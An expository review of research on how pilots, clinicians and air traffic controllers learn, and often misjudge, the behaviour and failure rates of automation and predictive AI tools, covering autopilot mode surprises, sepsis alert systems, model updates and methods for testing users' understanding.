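Suppose the program reads 1,000 scans. It finds two bleeds that radiologists missed, misses three that they found and raises 40 false alarms. A doctor who saw one of the two successes might think it excellent, while a colleague who spent a night dealing with false alarms might want to switch it off. Both would be judging it from real events without knowing the totals.

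Rare cases can also make a good forecast look wrong. Two of the Canadian residents mentioned miracles when discussing errors in survival estimates. But if the model's "14 weeks" is a median, about half of similar patients should live longer, and a few may live much longer. A doctor who remembers one patient surviving for two years could easily count an expected exception as a failure. Postill and colleagues suggest giving a range of survival times instead of an exact number, which would make such exceptions less surprising.

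Burger and Ghosh's commentary misreports a case it uses to illustrate the dangers of LLMs. They write that two New York lawyers were disbarred in 2023 after relying on legal references that an LLM had invented. The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 but did not disbar them. The article cited for the story is from 2019.

These examples show that professionals tell and repeat striking stories, but not that the stories outweigh better evidence. None of these studies gave professionals both a story and an error rate and measured the effect of each, and none compared professionals with the public. A suitable experiment would give all participants the same error rate, tell half about one dramatic failure, and ask everyone how often they expected the system to fail. Until someone runs it with clinicians or pilots, it would be premature to assume that their training protects them from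 being swayed by such stories.

### When a rough comparison is good enough

Comparing a new system with ChatGPT is quick and easy, while finding out how the new system works takes time, and the manufacturer may not have published the details. A first guess from this comparison can therefore be useful even when part of it is wrong, as long as the person is willing to revise it.

Some concerns about ChatGPT also raise good questions about other systems. In *The role of ChatGPT in clinical practice*, clinicians' main concerns about its credibility were outdated training data and a lack of medical validation. A doctor with the same concerns about a survival model would ask when the patients in its training data were treated and whether anyone had tested its predictions. These are among the most important questions about the model, and she could ask them without understanding how it calculates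 its estimates.

The comparison with ChatGPT is even closer when the new tool is also an LLM. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested cockpit assistants with 23 pilots in simulations of fatal accidents. A simple assistant that gave occasional warnings could greatly improve safety, but a naive design could increase the number of fatal accidents because the LLM made things up. A pilot who had seen ChatGPT invent a reference would have had good reason to be wary of the naive design.

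Comparisons with other medical tools also mislead, each in a different way. A risk calculator and a survival model both turn facts about a patient into an estimate. But doctors usually enter a calculator's few inputs themselves, while a survival model may take many from the medical record automatically, so doctors are less likely to notice when one of the model's inputs is wrong or missing.

One of the Welsh retirees called AI "the computer equivalent of a Cochrane review", which is a systematic summary of the research on a medical question. Both draw on many earlier cases, but a Cochrane review also includes an assessment of the quality of its evidence. A predictive model includes no such check unless its developers take care over the data, and it can learn that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other.

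An intensive care physician in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* thought AI should extend the physical examination, "just like ultrasound", but with more caution. That is a sensible role for AI, but many predictive models differ from ultrasound because they give the doctor a finished interpretation instead of an image to interpret.

Future products may be harder to judge by a single comparison. Burger and Ghosh propose systems in which an LLM talks to the user while a separate, explainable machine-learning model makes the recommendation. A survival tool built this way could give the same estimate every time while its explanation varied or included something invented. A doctor's experience of ChatGPT would help in judging the explanation but would help little in judging the estimate.

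## What daily use teaches professionals, and what it cannot show them

Once professionals start using a system, they can check the expectations they formed from colleagues and familiar products. Daily use corrects many mistaken beliefs, but it teaches people very little about what the system rarely does.

### Fifteen pilots over 18 months

The best long-term record of this learning comes from airline pilots and concerns conventional automation. For *Measuring Change in Pilots’ Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight* (2007), Edwin Hutchins followed pilots moving to the Airbus A320 from the DC-8, the Fokker 100 and the Boeing 737. According to his 2012 slides on the study, 15 pilots gave interviews in the first few days of training, when they had little more than preconceptions to go on. Fourteen did so in their first few months of airline service, 13 after about a year and seven after about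 18 months. In the later interviews, they recalled the last flight they had flown themselves. For about half of the interviews, a researcher also watched the pilot at work from a spare cockpit seat.

The transcripts came to 336,000 words. For each round of interviews, Hutchins counted how often pilots used each of 22 terms related to automatic flight, including technical terms and jargon. He took more frequent use of a term as a sign that the idea had become more prominent in their thinking.

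He also measured which terms the pilots used in similar ways. He counted how often each word occurred with every other word, then compared the lists of counts for each pair of terms. "Gem" and "jewel", for example, would score as similar because they occur with many of the same words, even if nobody uses both in one sentence. If the pattern of similarities changes between interviews, the pilots may have reorganised their ideas as well as learned new words.

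The main change was in how pilots talked about two families of modes. In a selected mode, the pilot dials in a target, such as a heading, and the autopilot follows it. In a managed mode, the flight management computer calculates the targets from the route the crew entered. Pilots still talked more about selected modes after a year and after 18 months, but by 18 months terms for managed modes were becoming more common. Hutchins concluded that pilots master selected modes first, and that their mental models of the more complex managed modes were still changing when the study ended.

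Managed descent caused most of the conceptual problems. In this mode, the computer plans a descent path that meets the route's altitude and speed limits and lets the aircraft keep to the planned speeds with its engines at idle. Another slide, *Mode Behavior*, explains why this is confusing. Other aircraft usually descend at idle too, but they control their speed by raising or lowering the nose. In a managed descent, the autopilot uses the nose to stay on the path, so a pilot might expect the engines to control the speed. But the display shows the engines at idle, which looks like the descent the pilot already knows.

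Pilots worked out much of this for themselves. In *What Pilots Learn About Autoflight While Flying On The Line* (2001), an earlier paper from the project, Hutchins and Barbara Holder reported that pilots seemed to understand the automation through a few simple conceptual models, which their training had not included. The researchers later helped redesign the A320 course on managed descent.

The word counts measure what pilots talked about, which can differ from what they understood. Air traffic controllers often tell crews to fly a particular heading or altitude, which pushes them to use selected modes. A pilot recalling such a flight would mention those modes often, however well he understood the others. Only seven pilots remained in the last round, so the change after the first year could also reflect who had dropped out. The conclusion about managed descent is better supported because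 it also draws on what the pilots said about it.

### How exceptions drop out of a pilot's rules

More flying might have closed these gaps, but experience can also create new ones. *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998) describes two ways in which pilots' mental models of conventional automation shrink with use. Javaux worked out the rules by which a Boeing 737's autopilot changes modes and found 44 for just four modes. The operations manual was incomplete and sometimes wrong, so he also had to consult instructors and a maintenance engineer and use a simulator.

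A user's mental model of a system can shrink by losing conditions that almost never matter. A 737 pilot can hold the current altitude by pressing the altitude hold switch, but only if the autopilot is not already following the glide slope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Pilots use the switch several times on a normal flight, nearly always away from the glide slope, so they come to remember the rule as "press the switch to hold altitude". If a controller then asks for level flight late in an approach, the pilot may press the switch repeatedly with no effect. The pilot can make it work by disconnecting the autopilot, turning off both flight directors (the displays that show pilots where to steer), reconnecting the autopilot and then pressing the switch.

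Pilots also extend a rule to similar cases. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels off as the aircraft nears the altitude the crew has set. Some pilots assume that it will do the same in a go-around, when the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. But in go-around mode, it levels off only if the set altitude is more than 1,000 feet above the point where the go-around began and the trim, which balances the aircraft's nose up or down, is within certain limits. Both conditions are met in most go-arounds, and go-arounds are rare, so a pilot's own experience will usually confirm the simpler rule. If either condition is not met, the aircraft will climb past the altitude at which the pilot expects it to level off.

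Some rules come up so rarely that pilots may not know them. For example, if a 737 can't maintain the selected rate of climb without losing too much speed, the autopilot switches to another mode to protect the aircraft. Javaux reported that some pilots didn't know about this change, which makes it a likely source of automation surprises.

Javaux called his results preliminary. He designed the theory partly to explain gaps that the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods had already found in pilots' knowledge. He also relied on instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena to estimate how often each condition arose. In several cases, though, he predicted a difficulty that nobody had reported to him, and the instructors then confirmed it.

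Mental models of machine learning systems could lose conditions in the same way. After a summer of good weather, a pilot could easily shorten "this camera system finds runways in clear daylight" to "this camera system finds runways". Javaux could write down the conditions that 737 pilots had forgotten because engineers had built them into the system, but the developers of the camera system may not know all the conditions in which it fails.

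### Warnings that fade when nothing happens

Users can forget a limit even after being told about it. The main evidence comes from ordinary drivers, not professionals, using adaptive cruise control. This is conventional automation that holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested how drivers' beliefs about the system changed with experience. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes this experiment and a later one on real roads.

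In the experiment, 51 people who had never used the system drove the same 56-kilometre stretch of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. One group had read a correct description of the system, another had read one that left out its problems, and a third had read one that added problems that never occurred. All three groups used the same system, and the beliefs of the second and third groups moved towards those of the first. The third group gradually stopped believing in the added problems.

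The researchers also gave drivers a visual task to work on as they drove, to see when they turned their attention back to the road. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in situations where the system might fail. Drivers who hadn't read about those failures cut back on it only after meeting one. By the second drive, the third group was already less alert to the imaginary problems.

Learning by use seemed to help in this part of the experiment, because forgetting an imaginary problem makes a mental model more accurate. But in the road study, drivers also tended to forget real limits that they had read about and not met. The fifteen drivers, all new to adaptive cruise control, read the relevant parts of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times in two months. Most of their learning took place on the first drive, and it levelled off after the fifth, or about three and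 a half hours of driving.

The drivers could not tell a false warning from a warning about a rare problem, because in both cases nothing happens on an ordinary drive. Professionals might retain such warnings longer because they train regularly, but neither study tested that.

### What 300 uses can show

An uneventful record proves little about a system's reliability. Suppose a system fails once in every 1,000 uses on average, and each use carries the same risk. Someone who uses it 300 times has about a 74% chance of never seeing it fail (0.999 to the power of 300).

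The same calculation shows which failure rates a clean record rules out. If a system failed in 1% of uses, a run of 300 uses without a failure would happen only about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, 300 clean uses therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean uses gives this limit approximately. A user with that record still can't tell whether the system fails once in 200 uses or once in a million.

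| Uses | Chance of seeing no failure if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Failure rates that a clean record rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 97% | Above about 10% |
| 300 | 74% | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | 5% | Above about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Practically zero | Above about 0.01% |

If 100 colleagues each use the system 300 times, on average about 74 will see no failures, 22 will see one and four will see more. Those who have seen none may consider the system flawless, while those who have seen one might put the failure rate at 1 in 300, more than three times the true rate. Their experiences differ only by luck, but they could disagree about the system for years.

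If they pool their records, they will have 30,000 uses and about 30 failures, enough for an estimate that none of them could have made alone. The failure rate is around 1 in 1,000, with a 95% range from roughly 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 700.

Professionals can't learn how often a system fails from swapping stories alone. Five failures discussed in a break room could have come from 5,000 uses, a rate of 1 in 1,000, or from 500,000 uses, a rate of 1 in 100,000. People don't tell stories about ordinary uses, so listeners can't know which rate is right unless somebody has also counted the uses.

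Assuming that every use carries the same risk overstates how much experience can teach. Suppose the runway camera fails only in snow, and 2% of landings are in snow. An overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then means the camera fails on one snowy landing in 20. A pilot with 300 landings will have made about six in snow, and six without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 39%. A hundred colleagues who fly only in a warm climate would add nothing to what the pilot knows about the camera in snow.

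The arithmetic is also valid only if people recognise a failure when they see one. That is often a reasonable assumption for a system that finds runways, but less so for one that predicts illness.

### What clinicians learned from sepsis alerts

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS, a predictive model that warns of sepsis. Their 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States had been using it for at least six months. None of the clinicians fully understood the machine learning, but they said they had learned how the system worked by watching it in different situations and with different types of patient. Many also relied on a colleague's or department head's endorsement, or on what they had read about how the developers built and tested it.

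The clinicians learned more from watching TREWS about its usefulness than about how it worked. All 20 preferred it to the hospital's previous sepsis alert, conventional automation that fired when a patient met fixed criteria. But most could not explain how the new system's logic differed, and they often thought it was better only because it used more measurements. Some assumed it still checked each measurement against a threshold, when it actually used patterns learned from past records to combine a patient's history and current condition into a risk score.

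The threshold theory was wrong about the model, but it was an easy mistake to make. At the clinicians' request, the hospital's version held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so clinicians who held the theory would find something abnormal each time they looked. The delay also let clinicians check an alert against the patient's condition, which Henry and colleagues think helped them trust the system.

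Clinicians had far more chances to learn about false alarms than about missed cases. In two years of data from five hospitals, 38% of the TREWS alerts that clinicians evaluated turned out to be sepsis, so anyone who answers a few alerts a week will soon get a feel for false alarms. TREWS also missed 18% of sepsis cases, but it gave no alert for those, so clinicians would have to notice the absence of a warning they might have expected.

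*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020) shows how two groups can learn different things from the same predictive model. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency physicians at Duke University Hospital, starting four months after the hospital introduced a model called Sepsis Watch. The nurses monitored every emergency department patient's risk score and phoned the physicians about those at high risk. The nurses spoke well of the model's accuracy, while the physicians trusted it less.

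Part of the reason may be that the nurses and physicians saw different samples of the model's work. The nurses could follow all the scores, some later met patients the model had flagged, and the team running the program gave them figures on its success. The physicians mostly encountered the model through phone calls, sometimes about patients they were already treating. One remembered several false alarms and at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call. Several physicians asked to hear about cases that they had missed and the model had caught, which they couldn't easily have counted themselves. Another reason may be that three of the nurses but only one of the physicians had helped develop the program.

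One physician would "pretty much bet you money" that ordering blood cultures, which test for infection, would bring a call from Sepsis Watch 60 minutes later. The timing makes sense, because the model updated its scores every hour. The physician concluded that the algorithm gave blood cultures a lot of weight, and may have been right. But physicians order blood cultures for patients who appear to have an infection, so the model could have been responding to the same vital signs and laboratory results that prompted the order. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the model's scores for similar patients with and without the test, which is hard to do from memory during a shift.

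Acting on a warning can also destroy the evidence that it was right. A nurse complained that some physicians wouldn't treat patients who looked stable, although the warnings were meant to prompt treatment before patients got worse. If a physician does treat such a patient and the patient stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm. Individual cases can't settle whether it was, but a trial can test the warnings by comparing many patients treated with and without them. Some clinicians who used TREWS, a sepsis warning system, said that trial evidence would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. Others said they would be persuaded if they dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis, which is much weaker evidence.

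### How air traffic controllers learn where to trust a tool

Air traffic controllers can often check a warning sooner, because the radar shows them within minutes how close two aircraft come. *Trustworthy AI*, the 2025 study of UK controllers, and *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) report fieldwork in two operations rooms. The tools they describe include software that predicts conflicts between aircraft from the instructions controllers have issued. Neither study calls these tools machine learning, and the AI agents that prompted the research are still under development.

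The controllers learned where a tool was reliable and where it wasn't, which the researchers call its "trust contours". One controller said at least half of the possible conflicts a tool flagged "were never conflicts", so controllers had to learn to weed them out. Another thought 90% of a tool's work was "spot on" and was wary in the few situations where it had caught the controller out before. These figures are impressions, possibly of different tools, and neither study reports checking them against the tools' records.

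A controller who knows where a tool tends to fail can check it at the right moments, which would be difficult with only an overall failure rate. But this knowledge depends on someone having already encountered the failure. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers also draw on their understanding of how a tool works, compare it with their other tools, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone. Comparing tools is particularly useful because it can expose a failure nobody has seen before, if the tools don't share the same fault.

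Controllers work in regular groups called watches, whose members share tips about their tools. One controller said that watches differ in how they interpret information and use equipment. Each watch may have adapted to its own airspace, or passed on its own habits. Working in watches also limits what members can learn from each other, because people who handle the same traffic on the same shifts are likely to meet many of the same situations. A colleague from another watch may know about failures that none of them has seen.

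### When an update changes the errors

An update to a system can make what a professional has learned about its failures out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a predictive model to decide which patients need extra support after leaving hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients.

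Suppose a doctor's old model made 50 mistakes in 1,000 patients, all of them on younger patients, whose results she knew to check. The new model makes only 20, but all on elderly patients, whose results she accepts. If she caught every mistake before, the number she misses has risen from zero to 20, even though the new model is better.

To test the idea, the researchers hired online workers, not professionals, to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer or work out the right one themselves. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and working out the answer earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on objects that were both blue and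 square.

After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better than they would have without an update. For others, Marvin also began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn again where Marvin failed.

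The payments help explain why. The extra accuracy was worth 0.2 cents per object to a player who knew exactly when to accept, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Trusting Marvin once where it had started to fail cost 16 cents. The researchers chose a large penalty to imitate high-stakes work, so the result might not hold where mistakes matter less.

They also checked whether ordinary retraining produces such new errors. They trained predictive models on 200 examples, trained replacements on 5,000, and measured the share of each old model's correct answers that its replacement also got right. The replacements performed better overall, but this share ranged from 40% to 76% and was lowest for a model that predicted deaths in hospital. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is an unusually drastic update, so smaller updates may be less disruptive.

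Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the new model during training for errors on cases the old model got right. In the researchers' tests, a modest penalty preserved more of the old correct answers with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one made the new model noticeably less accurate.

How quickly people can relearn a system depends partly on the pattern of its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) showed that the simplicity and randomness of an AI's errors affect people's mental models of it. Players could more easily learn when the AI would fail if its errors followed a rule that had few conditions and always held. Many real models fail in ways that no short rule describes, so a clinician may need far more than a few dozen cases to learn a new version's weaknesses.

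Updates change conventional automation too. On the Boeing 737, how much speed the aircraft must lose before the autopilot abandons a selected rate of climb depends on the version of the flight management software. Such changes may be harder to spot when a product relies on another company's AI service, as many products built on LLMs do, because the service can change while the product looks the same.

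Even after an update that introduces no new errors, users have to relearn when to rely on the system. A player who still checked every blue square after Marvin had started to judge the large ones correctly gave up 4 cents each time. This under-reliance can last indefinitely, because people who never accept an answer may not find out that it has become reliable.

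## How well professionals can explain the systems they use

Professionals can use a system competently for years without being able to explain what it does. An observer may not notice, because a pilot can press the right button from memory without understanding the autopilot. Researchers have five main ways of finding out whether someone understands a system. The table applies each of them to altitude capture, a conventional automated function that levels an aircraft off at the altitude its crew has set.

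| Method | How it could test a pilot's understanding of altitude capture | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Describe a flight that climbed past its set altitude, and ask why | Knowledge the pilot has but doesn't write down |
| Simulator | Change the pilot's instructions during a level-off, and watch | Situations the researchers left out, and the reasons behind a correct action |
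| Self-rating | Ask how well the pilot understands altitude capture | Gaps the pilot doesn't know about |
| Factual test | Ask which mode comes after capture | Whether the pilot can use the fact in flight |
| Formal comparison | Write down the autopilot's rules and the pilot's, and search for differences | What real pilots believe, unless someone has asked them |

Researchers have used most of these methods on pilots and conventional automation. For doctors and machine learning, they have relied mainly on self-ratings.

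### Explaining five autopilot surprises

In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots short written accounts of automation surprises and asked them to list as many explanations as they could, whether or not the event could happen in the aircraft they currently flew. The accounts covered five events, all involving conventional automation. To keep the questionnaire short, each pilot received three of them, including one that everybody received. The researchers excluded 24 questionnaires because too much was unclear or missing, which left 178.

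A pilot's explanation was acceptable if it named an accurate cause, even if the pilot didn't say how that cause had produced the behaviour. Suggested fixes and answers that ignored the facts of the event were not acceptable.

| Event | What the aircraft did | Pilots giving only acceptable explanations | Pilots giving none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Localizer intercept | After a sharp turn towards the radio beam that leads to the runway, it flew through the beam and tried to rejoin it from the other side | 83% | 9% |
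| Altitude capture | It was about to level off when the pilot set a new altitude below it, and it kept climbing | 49% | 42% |
| Turn after take-off | The pilot selected a turn away from a hill, and it kept flying straight ahead | 48% | 32% |
| Runway change | The pilot correctly entered a new runway, and it stayed on its old heading | 29% | 58% |
| Vertical navigation | The pilot correctly programmed a descent, and it missed the altitude limits on the way down | 21% | 61% |

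The remaining pilots gave a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable explanations.

The article's abstract gives a different range, 19% to 86%, but those figures appear to be numbers of pilots misprinted as percentages. Of the 89 pilots who received the vertical navigation event, 19 (21%) gave only acceptable explanations. All 178 pilots received the turn after take-off, and 86 of them (48%) gave only acceptable explanations, the largest number of pilots for any event.

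Neither rank nor flight hours predicted how well a pilot did, even though the captains averaged 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418. Where pilots had learned about automation made no measurable difference either. Pilots with more experience of automation did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most flight hours pass without surprises, so they may add little to a pilot's ability to explain one.

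The pilots' opinions of their own knowledge were a poor guide to their performance. Only eight said they knew a "small" or "very small" amount about aircraft automation. Their ratings of how understandable they found the flight management computer did not predict performance on any of the five events. Pilots who rated the computer as more predictable did explain more, but they may have found it predictable because they understood it. The result therefore doesn't suggest that telling pilots the computer is predictable would help.

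The percentages probably understate what the pilots knew. They wrote only 1.5 explanations per event on average, and some may have lacked patience rather than knowledge. The account of the vertical navigation event was also very brief and gave them little information. Mauro and colleagues concluded that understanding fell as the automation became more complex. Their reasons for the ranking are more persuasive than the ranking itself, because they had only five events, which differed in other ways too.

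### Why a missed altitude is hard to explain

The localizer event was easy because pilots face the same problem when they fly by hand. An aircraft that approaches the beam too fast, at too sharp an angle and too close to the transmitter will overshoot unless the pilot turns early or banks more steeply than usual. The autopilot has the same problem but may not be able to exceed its programmed limits. A pilot can work this out without knowing anything else about the autopilot.

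After take-off, the autopilot does not turn the aircraft until it reaches a certain altitude. Most aircraft neither display this altitude nor let the crew change it, so the pilot has to remember that the rule exists. Experience of flying by hand doesn't teach the rule, because a pilot flying by hand can turn whenever it is safe.

Vertical navigation is even harder to explain, because it depends on a calculation that the pilot can't see. Suppose the computer has to bring an aircraft down 20,000 feet before a crossing point. It plans to descend at 2,000 feet a minute while covering six nautical miles a minute, so it starts down 60 miles out. If a tailwind increases the speed to seven miles a minute, the aircraft will reach the point after about 8.6 minutes, having lost only about 17,100 feet, and will be nearly 2,900 feet too high. A real computer would try to correct the error on the way down,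 which makes its behaviour harder to follow. It doesn't always warn the crew when the aircraft will miss a limit.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a case from a survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots. Air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots had worked out that the outdated altitude was the cause and started down, the aircraft had to descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the computer's planned path.

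The runway change event adds a further difficulty because the same action sometimes works. Each runway has its own approach procedure, so changing the runway can leave a gap in the programmed route, and the computer may then keep the aircraft on its last heading. If the pilot makes the change before the aircraft reaches a point that both approaches share, there is no gap and the aircraft turns as expected. Someone who has seen both outcomes but doesn't know about the shared point could reasonably conclude that the computer is erratic.

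### What a simulator reveals

Pilots answering a written question have time to think and know that something has gone wrong. To see what pilots could do in flight, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline and averaged 1,011 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller, and an observer recorded the pilots' actions and asked them questions during quiet parts of the flight.

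Most of the 20 pilots had no trouble with routine jobs such as changing the route or programming a holding pattern, but they did much worse on less common ones. Just before take-off, the researchers asked them how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake. They left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which would push the throttles forward again unless the aircraft was going faster than 64 knots.

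The follow-up questions show why the choice of method matters. When the researchers asked the 16 pilots directly about disconnecting the autothrottle, three realised their mistake. They had the knowledge but had not used it, which psychologists call inert knowledge. Those three would have got full marks on a factual test. One of the four pilots who had answered correctly thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise, but an observer who only watched would have given him full marks too.

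Other gaps could have mattered just as much in an emergency. Near the end of the flight, while the autopilot was following the radio beams down to the runway, the researchers asked the pilots how to switch off that mode if a controller suddenly ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Later the researchers made the glide slope signal fail. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display where the indication had disappeared.

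The experienced pilots did clearly better than the trainees on only three tasks. For example, all 14 could program an unplanned descent to avoid traffic, but five of the six trainees could not. The groups were too small to reveal modest differences, but the result broadly matches what Mauro and colleagues found. The experienced pilots had learned some procedures by flying the aircraft, but the larger gaps in their knowledge remained.

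These figures are a poor measure of how much of the system pilots misunderstood overall, because the researchers built the flight around problems that other pilots had already reported. The pilots also described the abandoned take-off instead of performing it. In a real one, they might feel the throttles move and hold them back, as two of them said they would.

Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots overestimated their own understanding, because the problems in the simulator were worse than surveys had led them to expect. That comparison is weak, because the surveys covered different pilots and because nearly half of the 135 pilots who answered Sarter and Woods's own survey agreed that the 737-300 had modes they didn't understand. A remark from one of the simulator pilots, about a situation he had never thought about before, is more revealing: "I never knew that I did not know this." Even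 an honest pilot can't report a gap like that in a self-rating.

### Comparing the pilot's rules with the autopilot's

Formal comparison can in principle cover every situation, whereas simulators can test only a few. The researcher writes one set of rules for how the machine behaves and another for how its user believes it behaves, then searches for a sequence of events after which the two give different results.

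In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this method to an incident from a NASA simulator study. A captain was climbing to 5,000 feet with altitude capture armed, so the autopilot was set to level off there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain selected a faster rate of climb. The aircraft went straight through 5,000 feet, and he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He took over and levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

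The rules behind this incident fit into two small tables, simplified here from Rushby's version. The first is for the autopilot. Each row is a state the autopilot can be in, and each column shows what happens after a particular event.

| Autopilot's state | Aircraft gets near the set altitude | Pilot selects a rate of climb | Aircraft reaches the set altitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climbing, capture armed | Starts capturing | No change | Levels off |
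| Capturing | No change | Climbs with capture off | Levels off |
| Climbing, capture off | No change | No change | Keeps climbing |

The second table is for a pilot who believes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the set altitude or the pilot turns it off.

| Pilot's belief | Aircraft gets near the set altitude | Pilot selects a rate of climb | Aircraft reaches the set altitude |
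| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It will level off | No change | No change | Levels off |
| It won't level off | No change | No change | Keeps climbing |

At the start of the climb, capture is armed and the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, so the tables agree. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot starts capturing. The pilot's table has no such state, but the pilot's expectation is still correct, because a capturing autopilot will also level off. If the pilot now selects a rate of climb, the autopilot enters the state in the bottom row of its table and will climb without limit, while the pilot still expects it to level off. A few seconds earlier, the same action would have changed only how fast the aircraft climbed.

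The captain's explanation was therefore wrong. Capture had armed, and his own action had cancelled it. The display showed the cancellation only by blanking the "ALT" label. The two events were a tenth of a second apart, so he had no chance to notice. Knowing the full rule would have helped only if it had made him wary of changing the rate of climb so close to the set altitude.

Anyone can find the mismatch by hand in an example this small. Rushby used a program that tries the events in every possible order, and it found the same sequence in 0.24 seconds. Such programs routinely check designs with tens of millions of states, and they can also check repairs. Leveson and Palmer had proposed a change to the autopilot to prevent this surprise. When Rushby added it to the rules, the program found a new mismatch, in which telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude would cancel the capture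 without the pilot expecting it.

The second table is the weak part because Rushby wrote down a belief that seemed plausible without asking any pilots what they believed. He also didn't know whether his rules matched the real autopilot in every detail. The comparison proves that a pilot with this belief would sooner or later be surprised, but not that any pilot has it. The questionnaire results make it more likely that some do, since 42% of the pilots who received the altitude capture event could not explain it, and that event also depends on the capturing state. Rushby suggests building a more realistic pilot's table by starting from the training material and removing the conditions that rarely matter, since pilots tend to forget those.

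Researchers can also compare the machine's rules with what its displays show. Rushby cites work by Degani and Heymann on an autopilot whose displays did not give pilots enough information to predict what it would do. Training pilots to read those displays could not have solved the problem.

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues found a similar problem in the aircraft model that crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. Several automatic systems could move its stabilizer, the tail surface that helps hold the nose up or down. One was MCAS, new software that most people outside Boeing first heard of after the crashes. The Indonesian crew did not know it existed. Pulling back on the control column would stop the autopilot if it was wrongly pushing the nose down, but would not stop MCAS, because the designers had disabled the column's cutoff switch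 whenever MCAS was active. A pilot who couldn't tell which system was moving the stabilizer therefore couldn't predict whether pulling back would work. The researchers knew where to look because the accidents had already happened, but Boeing's engineers could have done the same analysis during design.

Formal comparison is much harder to apply to machine learning, because nobody can write a sepsis model's weights out as a short table of rules to compare with a nurse's beliefs. The method could still help with the parts of a product that engineers write by hand, such as the rule that made TREWS hold back alerts until a patient showed organ dysfunction. A nurse who didn't know about that rule could take the lack of an alert to mean that the model had found nothing.

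### What doctors say they know about machine learning

Most research on doctors' knowledge of AI relies on self-ratings, the weakest of the five methods. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 questionnaire studies of physicians and trainees. Of the 76 that measured knowledge of AI, 66 asked people to rate their own knowledge and only 10 tested it.

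The reviewers combined the studies that reported levels of knowledge and estimated that 19.6% of physicians and trainees had high knowledge of AI and 36.3% had low knowledge. These figures are nearly meaningless because they mix self-ratings with test scores, and because the studies disagreed so much that an average describes none of them well. In addition, 101 of the 115 studies asked about AI in medicine generally, not about any particular system.

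*Readiness to Embrace Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Doctors and Students* (Boillat, Nawaz and Rivas, 2022) uses a typical self-rating. In late 2020, 105 doctors and 102 medical students rated their familiarity with ten terms on a scale that included 1 (had never heard of the term), 3 (understood it) and 5 (could confidently explain it).

| Term | Doctors' average | Students' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
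| Artificial intelligence | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Machine learning | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Neural networks | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Supervised machine learning | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Overfitting or underfitting | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Overfitting happens when a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new cases. It is one of the main reasons a model that looks excellent in development can perform poorly in a hospital, so the low scores are a little worrying. But a doctor can understand that a model may do worse on her patients than on the ones it learned from without knowing the term, and knowing it doesn't mean she knows which measurements the sepsis model on her ward uses. The researchers also recruited people through emails, LinkedIn and Twitter two years before ChatGPT was released, so the averages may be unrepresentative and out of date.

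Factual tests don't rely on people to judge their own knowledge, but they can cover the wrong topics. *Solicitude toward artificial intelligence among health care providers*, a 2025 study in Saudi Arabia, used 20 multiple-choice questions on topics such as AI's benefits, components and challenges. Someone could answer all 20 correctly without knowing when the AI on their own ward tends to fail.

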